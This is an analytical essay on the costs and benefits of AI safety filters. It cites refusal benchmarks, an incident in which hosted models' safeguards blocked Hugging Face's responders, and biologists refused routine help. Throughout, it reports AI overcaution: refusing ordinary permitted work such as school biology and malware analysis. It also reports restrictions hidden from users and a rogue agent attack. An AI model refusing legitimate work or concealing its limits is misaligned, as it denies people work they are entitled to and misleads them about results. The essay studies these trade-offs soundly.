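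A filter can refuse many requests and still be bad at spotting danger. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) built *BioSecBench-Refusal* from 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. One routine task involved designing proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as someone developing an antivenom might do.

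Most of these refusals came from the providers' filters, which seemed to react to alarming words. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model declined another 4%. The hazardous tasks were written to avoid obvious warning words, which makes the comparison deliberately hard on such filters, but a real attacker would avoid those words too.

Fable 5's launch filter went further than any of these. In June 2026 an anonymous user tested it with 120 harmless exam questions and published the results as *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. The filter blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology, one of which was about natural selection in giraffes. It blocked 11 of 15 questions on virology and none on computer security, mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Anthropic's average of fewer than 5% of sessions therefore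 doesn't show how often the filter could block a biology teacher.

Some of this loss comes from poor filters rather than caution itself. Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules, retrained it, and reported in August that biology requests went to a weaker model about 85% less often. Anthropic says the new version still generally catches harmful requests, but gives no figure for how many it misses. *BioTIER* (2026), which tested 52 models, likewise found that models can refuse more high-risk biology requests without refusing more of the others.

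### What defenders lost

Security staff often need to describe attacks in the same words attackers use. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests that students made to AI models while defending computer networks in a national competition. The models refused 12.2% of requests overall, but 34.3% of those about analysing malware and 43.8% of those about making systems harder to attack. These figures count vague answers as well as outright refusals. The models dated from 2024, so current rates may be quite different.

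The models refused 21.8% of students' requests that mentioned authorisation, compared with 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed the statements about authorisation from the same requests, refusals fell to 13.7%. A model has no way to check a claim of authorisation, and attackers make such claims too.

The clearest recent case is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models. This meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands, which the providers' safeguards blocked because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu.

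Hugging Face's business depends on open-weight models, so it has some interest in telling this story. But its account fits the test results, and Cisco Talos, a security research group, writes that switching models delayed the response. Most organisations would have found the switch harder because they don't have people who can set up another model during an attack.

Evidence about the harm from withholding a whole model is weaker. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the US government to reverse its June order. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, argued that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. She was at least partly right, since Anthropic's new classifier flags harmless coding and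 debugging more often.

According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), however, the signatories pointed out that GPT-5.5, other Claude models and a Chinese model could do what Amazon had got Fable 5 to do. If so, defenders could have used those models for the same work, so losing Fable 5 hurt them less, which weakens the signatories' argument. Losing Mythos 5 probably hurt its vetted users more, because it had no close substitute. Nobody knows how many flaws they would have fixed in the weeks without it.

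Other claims about the suspension are also hard to quantify. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes British member of parliament Tom Tugendhat, who complained that dozens of hospitals and companies doing vital research had lost access overnight. According to a Council on Foreign Relations article, the United States should want allies such as Japan to strengthen their infrastructure, partly because American bases there depend on local power and water.

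### What scientists lost

Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick describe a typical frustration in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026). They asked several models how a soap-like chemical helps remove human material from a patient's sample so that researchers can study the microbes in it. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Quick, an expert on the subject, gave 75% to a $2.15 answer from the older Opus 5 and 85% to a five-cent answer from an open-weight DeepSeek model. This was one question with one grader, so it is weak evidence of which model is better at biology, but it shows how easily some blocked scientists can find another model.

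For harder problems there may be no equal substitute. Anthropic said in August that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design went to Opus 5. Anthropic also believes AI could do the most good in biology and medicine. If it is right, the lost research may be the largest downside of assuming the worst, but nobody has estimated it.

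Fortune (2026) reports that open-source developers and AI safety experts objected to Fable 5's restrictions on developing advanced language models. Anthropic had hidden these restrictions from users. It apologised and made them visible, since a researcher who doesn't know that a safeguard has interfered may mistake the result for the model's real ability.

### Would developers stop improving their safeguards?

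If safeguards don't lower a model's assessed risk, its developer has less reason to pay for better ones. Under the strict view, the weakly and strongly guarded models in the earlier hypothetical example would get the same score, so the company with strong safeguards would face the same restrictions as the company with weak ones.

A little evidence suggests that credit motivates developers. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams, because it was relying on those safeguards to make a public release possible. But this is one company's account of one launch, and developers also worry about lawsuits, their reputations and government action. For instance, Anthropic improved its classifier after the June order, presumably to help get the order lifted.

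Security experts also warned Axios that companies might start removing abilities that defenders rely on, to avoid being punished for them. The article gives no example of a company doing this.

The strict view still rewards some useful work, such as filtering pretraining data and securing weights. Giving credit too easily also creates a bad incentive, because a company could earn credit with a simple filter and a confident announcement. The argument from incentives therefore supports giving credit only for safeguards that have passed serious tests.

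### Where blocked users go

Refusals push some users to switch to less guarded models, as Hugging Face and the two biologists did. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that refusals are forcing security companies to build products on several models and to host open-weight ones themselves. The alternatives are good enough to tempt them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models in two security evaluations and cost about half as much to run.

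These sources include no count of users who have switched because of refusals. Companies such as Airbnb chose Chinese models because they were cheap and easy to customise, so the growing use of open-weight models isn't good evidence that people are switching to avoid filters.

Switching also doesn't clearly make the world more dangerous. A biologist who moves to DeepSeek doesn't become an attacker. Hugging Face gained some privacy by switching, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) takes Hugging Face's case as a warning against cutting American organisations off from useful Chinese models.

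The more serious worry is that, in the long run, customers will move to developers with weak safeguards, who will then have more to spend on their next models. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports fears of this kind about American companies' Chinese rivals. After the June order, French politicians urged Europeans to support Mistral, whose Large 3 model had refused only one of 75 attempts to get plainly harmful help in *RefusalBench*. So far, though, this shift in customers is mostly a prediction.

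### The case for caution

Too little caution also does harm, but people notice it less, because blocked biologists complain and people who get dangerous help keep quiet. In Wintermute and colleagues' tests, even the strictest combination let through more than a third of the concealed hazards.

Anthropic's assessments found that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they couldn't find anywhere else. Anthropic also cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. In September, the company said it had stopped some researchers from using Claude for possible bioweapon work (Tom's Guide, *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*). A dangerous user may therefore be a trained scientist whose questions look much like Constantinides and Quick's.

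The precautionary argument is that when a possible harm is extreme and irreversible, a developer should act before it has proof. This can make sense for the wider filter in the earlier example, which wrongly blocked 44,000 requests for each extra harmful one it stopped. If a wrongful block costs the user $1 in lost time, the wider filter is worth having only if each extra harmful request would have done more than $44,000 of damage on average. Most requests for help with petty fraud would do less. But if one missed request in a million led to an attack that did $100 billion of damage, the average would be $100,000, and the wider filter would be worth having.

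A provider can also loosen a filter later, as Anthropic did with its biology filter two months after launch, but nobody can call back a pathogen that has started to spread. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) point out in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that safeguards are hard to set up without knowing how some AI systems will behave. That uncertainty is a reason to start with a wide safety margin and narrow it as evidence comes in.

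But caution can cause irreversible harm too. A patient may die waiting for a drug that would have arrived sooner if the research hadn't been blocked, and a hospital may be attacked through a flaw that a better model would have found. If each block cost $10 instead of $1, the wider margin would no longer be worth it, because the harmful request would have to do $440,000 of damage on average to justify it. And if a tiny chance of an enormous disaster were always enough to justify caution, almost no capable model could be deployed.

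The precautionary argument needs evidence that the model adds to what attackers can already do. It is strongest for advanced biology, where the worst outcome is a pandemic. It is weaker for most cybersecurity work, because the damage is usually smaller and easier to repair, and defenders need the same abilities to prevent it.

### What vetting can recover

Vetting users lets a provider block fewer harmless requests, because verified users are less likely to make harmful ones. If only one in 10 million of their requests is harmful, the original 99% filter would stop about 101,000 harmless requests for each harmful one, so a provider can reasonably use a much narrower margin for these users. Wintermute and colleagues similarly argue that a public chatbot and a restricted platform for verified scientists shouldn't have to meet the same standard. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program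 now gives professionals more permissive safeguards for biology.

The provider has to verify the account, because Campbell and colleagues found that telling a model about one's authority can backfire. Verification leaves out people who can't easily prove a professional need, such as students and hobbyists, and they depend on the public filter getting better.

Vetted access also leaves out anyone who hasn't applied before an emergency. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, blames Hugging Face's trouble on the lack of a verified route for people responding to attacks. She slightly overstates this, because OpenAI already had a vetted programme for defenders, which Hugging Face joined in July. But applying is little use once an attack has started, and Kelley is right that security teams should keep a vetted, self-hosted model ready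 as a backup.
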